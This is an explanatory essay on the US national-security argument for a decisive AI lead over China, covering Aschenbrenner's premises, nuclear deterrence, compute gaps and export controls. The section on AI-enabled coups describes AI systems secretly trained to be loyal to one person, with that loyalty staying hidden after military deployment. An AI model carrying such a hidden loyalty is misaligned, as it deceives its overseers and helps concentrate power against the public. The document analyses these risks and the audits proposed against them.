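# The US national security case for a decisive lead over China in advanced AI, and its critics

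## The argument for a decisive lead and where it came from

Advocates of a decisive lead in AI argue, on national security grounds, that the United States and its allies must build the most powerful AI well before China does, and then stay far enough ahead to settle the contest between the two countries. These advocates, whom reporters and opponents often call hawks, include members of Congress, researchers, investors and the heads of some AI companies, and their aims differ. Critics reply that pursuing such a lead pushes both countries to build dangerous systems in a hurry.

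Three terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled person can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. It could take a laboratory from AGI to superintelligence in a short time.

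A lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability, and writers usually measure it in months. A decisive advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to defeat a rival, including its nuclear forces, with little loss to itself. Much of the dispute is over whether a lead would produce a decisive advantage.

A lead in AI depends heavily on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. US and allied export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and aim to keep compute scarce there. A country short of compute can still steal a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. It can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

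### The commission of 2021

The 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Its 15 members came from technology, national security, business and universities, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense (The Next Web, 2021). The commission published its *Final Report* in March 2021.

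Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They judged China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The commission wanted $40 billion for federal AI research and development, as a down payment on hundreds of billions in later spending. It also wanted perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chipmaking, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. It called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the foundations in place for using AI widely. A new White House council, chaired by the vice president, would run technology strategy.

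The report also quantified the lead it sought in hardware, recommending that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microelectronics. A generation is one advance in manufacturing technology that makes chips faster or more efficient. VentureBeat interpreted the recommendation as meaning a lead over China.

Most of this programme would make sense even if nobody ever built AGI. Schmidt and Work's letter, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, lists the dangers as AI-driven disinformation, cyberattacks, commercial drones converted into smart weapons, and the spread of Chinese surveillance methods abroad. The commission preferred "targeted disentanglement" from China in the sectors that mattered most to security over a full technological break. Its chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* warned that cutting the ties between the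 two countries' researchers and firms could harm Americans. The commission also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology.

The commission went further towards cooperation on nuclear weapons. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* asked Washington to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such a promise, but they thought it could still help, because a government that trusts its rivals to keep humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions.

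Yet the same commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The two positions can be reconciled, because keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch didn't require the United States to give up anything it wanted, while a weapons ban would have put it at a considerable disadvantage if others cheated. Advocates of a decisive lead have since extended the commission's distrust of Chinese promises from autonomous weapons to AI as a whole.

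### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought superintelligence into the argument three years later. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says it did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document that the company considered sensitive, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In June he published a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) lists as Situational Awareness LP. He therefore stands to profit if the boom he forecast arrives, though this doesn't determine whether he is right.

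In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because he expected recent progress to continue. OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed another factor of about three, so the effective scale of training rose roughly tenfold each year. He thought four more years of this growth should bring another jump of similar size.

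The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument is an intelligence explosion. Once a model can do an AI researcher's job, a laboratory can run vast numbers of copies day and night, and he expected them to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He did not believe private companies could manage this. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote in the summary of "The Project", the part that forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In Lawfare, a legal and security publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

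*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites Aschenbrenner, examines the practical problems of the government project. It warns that data centres built from today's supply chains could contain components that China had sabotaged in advance, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

### The five premises

Aschenbrenner set out the strategic case most fully in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His argument has five premises.

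1. Superintelligence gives its first holder a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers working through a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared the likely result to the one-sided Gulf War of 1991, and thought the leader could destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before the rival fired them.

2. Victory by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be dangerous and lasting in a way that an American-led victory would not. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may one day refuse to obey. Robotic forces loyal to one leader would remove the risk of coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner did not claim to know the right values. He put his trust in democracy because it leaves room for experiment and for correcting mistakes.

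3. The United States can keep a useful lead but could lose it. American laboratories had the talent and the key algorithms. China, however, had in a decade built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the whole United States possesses, and weak security at the laboratories left both algorithms and model weights open to theft.

4. A lead buys time to make AI safe. A country two years ahead could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems. A country two months ahead would not dare.

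5. No agreement with China could do that job. The difficulty is breakout, a secret or sudden dash by one party to gain what the agreement forbids. The nuclear arms treaties of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, cheating could gain everything.

Several of these claims depend on the first. If superintelligence brought a large but ordinary military edge, which a rival could offset by other means, breakout would bring less benefit and an agreement would be easier to keep. A Chinese victory would also be harder to make permanent, at least outside China. The claim about safety has a different weakness, because a lead provides time for safety work only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead.

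Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on the technology's spread. He objects to making a bargain while the two countries are nearly equal and either might still win.

### Being ahead, dominance and monopoly

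People who speak of "winning" the AI race may have any of three aims. The most modest is to have better AI systems than China at any given moment. China would keep its own AI, armed forces and a working nuclear deterrent, and the world would still have at least two centres of power. The NSCAI's goal of a two-generation lead in chips fits this aim.

Dominance requires more, a decisive advantage. China might still have advanced AI, but it could not resist if the United States chose to use force. The United States would be the only centre of military power, however gently it behaved. Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "complete dominance" to describe what a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean.

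Under a monopoly, only one state or alliance would have superintelligence. Other countries would keep learning how to build it, so the monopolist would have to stop them by persuasion, payment or force for as long as it wanted to keep the monopoly. This would deliberately concentrate power in one centre, and the deal Aschenbrenner would offer a beaten China comes close to that. If the centre were an alliance, much would depend on which members held the model weights.

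A monopoly on a powerful technology does not guarantee dominance over a rival. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. Advocates who argue that sole possession of superintelligence would give a country control over a rival still need the premise that superintelligence is decisive.

### Who holds which premises

The boldest official version of the argument came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, published in November 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds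 at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the defense secretary would give the necessary goods a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that requires suppliers to fill defense orders first.

The USCC clearly held that the American lead was real and could be lost. It was vaguer about decisive advantage, saying that whoever led in key technologies would "tip the balance of power". Its recommendation for a crash programme to build AGI does not mention making AGI safe, and none of the chapter's key findings mentions AGI, so the USCC offered little argument for the programme. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the recommendation also lacked a specific investment strategy.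 Schmidt, the NSCAI's former chair, later opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) that February. They now lead the USCC as chair and vice chair, but its emphasis has shifted. According to Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI proposals in the commission's report of 18 November 2026 concern security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no AGI project. A USCC working paper from March, *Two Loops* (2026), had already cautioned that even successful limits on training compute might not stop China from gaining AI advantages through its factories and the data they produce.

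The Trump administration began to speak of dominance early. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race* and opened with Donald Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That phrase covers technology in general and does not necessarily mean the power to disarm China. The administration also did not, at that stage, present a lead as a way to gain time for safety work. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

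Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found support from both parties for staying ahead at a congressional hearing in June 2026. Lawmakers' worries are often closer to the NSCAI's than to Aschenbrenner's. On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairmen released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), written with the House Homeland Security Committee. Its foreword compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which was cheap and good enough to spread through American networks before Washington acted. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) text attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. This supports the premise that the lead could be lost. But American firms use Chinese models because they are cheap and nearly as good, and a stronger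 model in a US laboratory does not change the price, so the remedy is partly commercial.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). New chairs will set the committees' agendas, and they have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. Given the June hearing, the new majorities seem more likely to change the targets of oversight than the aim of staying ahead of China.

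Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closer than any of these bodies to Aschenbrenner's full argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that joined it. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argued that denying China millions of chips could produce a "unipolar world", at least for a time, and that a temporary lead might become durable. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully, which is the fourth premise almost word for word.

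Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner that the danger comes from only one side. His 2026 essay names the CCP as the greatest concern but also considers how democratic governments and AI companies like Anthropic might abuse such power. Anthropic now also argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

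## Whether a lead in AI would bring decisive power, and to whom

A country would have to be confident that it had a decisive advantage before using it, because even if its attack mostly succeeded, it could still lose several cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would meet this standard. In Situational Awareness, he contrasts it with stealth and hypersonic missiles, where a country that falls behind can make up for it with other strengths.

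### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times the manpower of a dug-in defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts this down to a technical lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

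If AI fits a century of military progress into ten years, each year of lead equals ten years at the old pace. A lead of two to three years would then equal 20 to 30 years, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A lead of six months would equal five years, and a lead of two months less than two. The Gulf War comparison therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of years, but offers little support for the same claim about a lead of months.

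Aschenbrenner argues separately that the shorter lead could be decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems well beyond it. The first superhuman systems might be enough on their own, for example by disabling an older military through hacking, or by directing small drone swarms that threatened every opposing leader. No past war resembles this scenario. Aschenbrenner calls it only "plausible" and says such systems would "perhaps" suffice.

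### Building the weapons and putting AI to use

The coalition won the 1991 Gulf War with equipment it had already built and its crews had trained on. A laboratory with superintelligence would at first have only designs. Suppose the United States designs a weapon a year before China does, but needs three years to test, build and field it while China needs two. Both armies would then receive it at the same time. Aschenbrenner accepts that China is better than the United States at building things, so this example is plausible. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why people treat model capabilities as decisive while manufacturing, energy and logistics "fade into the background".

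Aschenbrenner answers that AI would also automate manufacturing. Robot factories would make more robots, economic growth might reach tens of per cent a year, and the leader could turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones. But an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would need a decade to become ten times the size of a rival that started out equal and grew at 3 per cent, and the rival would see the factories going up. Software is subject to much less delay because copies cost so little, so a lead of months is most likely to matter in cyberattack.

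*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled whether such an economic lead would grow or fade. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it more widely, and spends the extra income on more hardware. Meanwhile the follower imitates and invests. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years, drew the other quantities at random from wide ranges, and ran thousands of simulations over 20 years.

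The economies moved back towards parity in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and on how fast capital could move, the leader finished with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made the 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up, which depended on the strength of the feedback. In 96 per cent of the 100-fold cases, better AI directly sped up further AI improvement, as in an intelligence explosion.

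Those percentages describe the ranges Sytsma chose and should not be read as odds. To set the upper limit on how strongly AI could improve itself, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after imitation and spillovers. If the leader kept less, runaway leads would be rarer. The model also assumes that the AI works as intended, and it leaves out alliances. Sytsma stresses that even a 100-fold income gap is not a decisive advantage in the military sense. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over it, but they have had little success in making it do things it doesn't want to do.

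Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University's Elliott School, objects to the emphasis on being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that new technologies change the balance between great powers more through their spread across an economy than through the original invention. One of his cases is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s and was widely expected to overtake the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, says Japan didn't because American employers used computers much more widely and had the software engineers to do it. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills in the same way.

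Advocates of a decisive lead can fairly reply that Ding's cases concern productivity over decades, and that a shortage of skilled people held back the slower adopters, whereas AGI would itself supply skilled labour. Some weapons also change the balance of power without spreading through an economy, as the atomic bomb did. Ding's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a better model will quickly make a country richer and stronger. It would have less force if there were an intelligence explosion, though even then an army would have to retrain and reorganise before it could use what the machines invented.

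*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how AGI could strengthen or weaken the United States and China. In its analysis, AGI does not automatically bring dominance. For governments deciding what to do with a modest lead, the framework is more useful than the idea of a race with a finishing line, but it doesn't rule out the sudden leap that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

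### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. As an early example, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". That rate would still let three missiles through, and although Israel could withstand three conventional hits, three nuclear ones might destroy three cities.

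Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. China's missiles number in the hundreds, and even a first strike that destroyed 99 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave six. If each warhead independently had a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 600 would be about one in 400 (0.99^600). Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds, since it would face only the surviving warheads. But if it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the six, at least one would get through almost half the time.

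Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI will probably not end deterrence. In the 80,000 Hours interview the following March, they discussed how it might. Submarines are the hardest target because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the attacker would need huge numbers of sensors, some of them in waters the other side patrols. The defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Missing even one submarine would ruin the attack, because a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads.

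Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. American satellites probably collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in them. It could shrink the area that an attacker had to search and bomb. Lalwani answers that the cheapest defences are low-tech, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. A country could take these precautions without advanced AI of its own. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that AI may help deceivers more than searchers and act as a "fog of war machine".

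The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some evidence about targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The campaign shows that AI can help an armed force choose and strike targets very quickly, but not that it can find every hidden launcher of a nuclear power within minutes. If the reports about Minab are right, the speed also came with errors that could cause a disarming strike to fail. AI also did not create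 American superiority over Iran, which existed long before.

Missile defence has about 30 minutes to detect a launch, separate warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy estimated that a system able to stop North Korea's arsenal could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and said it would not stop Russia's. The attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and could also use other means of delivery, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

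The remaining route is to cut off a rival's leaders from their weapons. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted cyberattack the most plausible way to do this, and the hardest to assess because outsiders don't know what weaknesses the command networks have. But governments have prepared for the loss of command. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically.

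An attacker would have to carry out all this at once, on the first attempt, with no full rehearsal. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty. An adviser who trusted the system would still be asking the president to order hundreds of nuclear launches based on an untested prediction.

Pimpale (2026), however, warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible, and that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. The US Navy's success at tracking Soviet submarines for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s is a partial precedent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could create opportunities for such a strike before a rival adapted. A breakthrough in analysing data that the United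 States already collects would be especially dangerous, since China might not notice it. Some strategists think even an imperfect first-strike capability would make American threats more credible, because losing two cities is so much better than losing 20.

That last position is a real advantage, but it falls short of the one Aschenbrenner claims, because he expects victory without significant casualties and a leader in that position expects to lose two cities. His claim therefore depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, followed by deployment too quick or too secret for China to counter. With slower progress, deterrence would probably survive, though a lead would still bring influence over matters that a nuclear power does not consider vital. The same reasoning applies if China gets ahead. American submarines would remain very hard to find, so losing the race would be bad for the United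 States but would not necessarily force it to submit.

Seeking a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. Horowitz (2026) expects that nuclear powers confident in their second-strike forces will be less likely to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. An American effort to locate Chinese submarines and launchers would weaken China's confidence in its forces. China might then build more warheads or let junior officers launch them, and either step would raise the risk of an accident.

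### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship. Robotic soldiers could enforce it, and loyal AI systems could examine each citizen for signs of dissent, with near-perfect lie detection. These tools might protect a regime from coups and revolts, but it would also need a decisive advantage over other countries to be safe from defeat by them. The fear of a permanent world dictatorship therefore depends on the argument that a lead in AI would bring decisive military power.

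Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that the same mechanism could work in democracies. Like Aschenbrenner, they start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace those people, removing the chance that they would refuse to cooperate.

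The three describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, and that loyalty might stay hidden even after the government deployed the system in its armed forces. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gather power until a coup became possible. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of this work by the research group Forethought, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. The argument is about what could happen, and no experiment has tested it. But it relies on the same premises about AI that Aschenbrenner uses against China, and it would be odd to accept them for China but not for the United States.

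He partly accepts this himself. He writes that anyone who held superintelligence would find the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition hard to resist, and he hopes that the American system of divided power would hold. An American victory would probably be safer than a Chinese one at the start, because the Chinese Communist Party already controls the army and the courts, whereas an American plotter would first have to get around judges, elections, state governments and rival companies. But those restraints might not last once machines could do the work of the people who now enforce them.

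Some measures that protect a lead would weaken the restraints. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share their best systems with several parties and audit them for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single secret national project, of the kind Aschenbrenner forecasts, would keep model weights safer from Chinese spies, but fewer outsiders could notice if a system was secretly loyal to the wrong person, and no rival company would have a comparable system.

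### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 was a small test of the American restraints. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

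In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

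So the company could refuse, sue and win in one court. A Chinese laboratory could not expect to do any of this against the party. But the government could also punish the company for refusing, at least while the appeal lasted. A company's refusal restrains the government only if other suppliers also refuse, and competition gives each of them a reason to take the contract. Courts and voters may also be too slow, because in an intelligence explosion the whole lead could last only a few months. These cases took months, and voters act even more slowly.

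The government's position has some merit too. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. Segal wants Washington to build strong relationships with them, and warns that politicising those relationships would slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology. A firm that can alter a model inside a military system has power that nobody elected it to hold, however good its reasons for wanting limits on surveillance. Buying from several independent suppliers would reduce the military's dependence on any one of them, but it would also make it easier for an official to find a supplier without such limits. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would bind the government whichever company it bought from.

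## How large the lead is, how it is kept and how much time it buys

A lead helps with safety only if it lasts long enough to do the safety work. Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead, which leaves room for a delay, with a two-month lead, which does not. Most estimates for 2026 fall between the two, closer to two months.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

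The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure in spring 2026. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate an ability θi for each model i and a difficulty δj for each task j. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θi − δj), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives even odds when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as good.

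DeepSeek's own published results imply a gap of only two months. But CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, which makes it much less likely that a developer had trained on the questions. The gap varies widely between tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one and scored three percentage points lower on the other two. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79, and on moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent.

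That contrast probably explains why some reports describe a vanishing gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). When both countries' models approach full marks, their scores converge however many months separate them. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

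Some evidence suggests a shorter lead. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. This is a comparison of open and closed models rather than of the US and China, but the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

None of these figures covers models that companies have not released publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, estimates that the American lead is "at least several months" and that Chinese laboratories also seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. Seven or eight months is a reasonable working figure, but nobody outside the laboratories can rule out four months or a year.

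### Compute and adoption

The American lead is much larger in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, who deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected. His middle assumptions put Huawei's output at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

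Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026 is nearly the same. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. Huawei's chips are weaker because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC is roughly two generations behind TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and that is the gap the NSCAI wanted. Huawei also cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside the processor in leading AI chips. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

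In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

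A shortage this severe ought to produce a lead of more than eight months. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate a 25-fold shortage equals about 27 months of growth. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia sells to many countries and Huawei is not China's only source of chips. Still, Chinese laboratories have clearly made up much of the difference in other ways. Anthropic credits their talent, but also systematic copying from American models and American chips obtained through loopholes. Closing the loopholes could lengthen the lead a good deal if they matter most, but the effect would be smaller if Chinese engineers have mainly learned to use computing power more efficiently. Anthropic answers that finding more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run experiments.

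The American lead is least secure in adoption. The two House chairmen's report of November 2026 names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting AI to work faster and selling it cheaply abroad. China may prefer to compete on adoption. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to reach AGI.

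### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could make enough AI chips with the 7-nanometre process it already had. He estimated that Huawei's chip at the time was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. That estimate is still fairly close. Epoch AI now puts Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar at about 3.4 times, assuming Huawei's best chip sells for $20,000. But he has been wrong so far about production, because China has not come close to making enough chips.

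He also thought China might build more power generation, and therefore more data centres, than the United States. China has abundant power but too few chips to use it on. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals.

His forecast about theft is the hardest to score because a successful theft could stay secret. He warned that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. The copying that American companies have publicly condemned is distillation, which needs no break-in. The remaining gap suggests that China does not have everything the American laboratories know, though a shortage of compute could produce the same gap even if it did.

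### How the tools work and where they leak

Export controls on finished chips affect Chinese laboratories immediately, while controls on chipmaking machines stop Chinese factories from making substitutes. The first Trump administration began restricting the machines, and the Biden administration went further. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and in December 2024 it extended the ban to high-bandwidth memory.

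In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the best one Nvidia could previously sell there. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026, and the government routed the chips through the United States to collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

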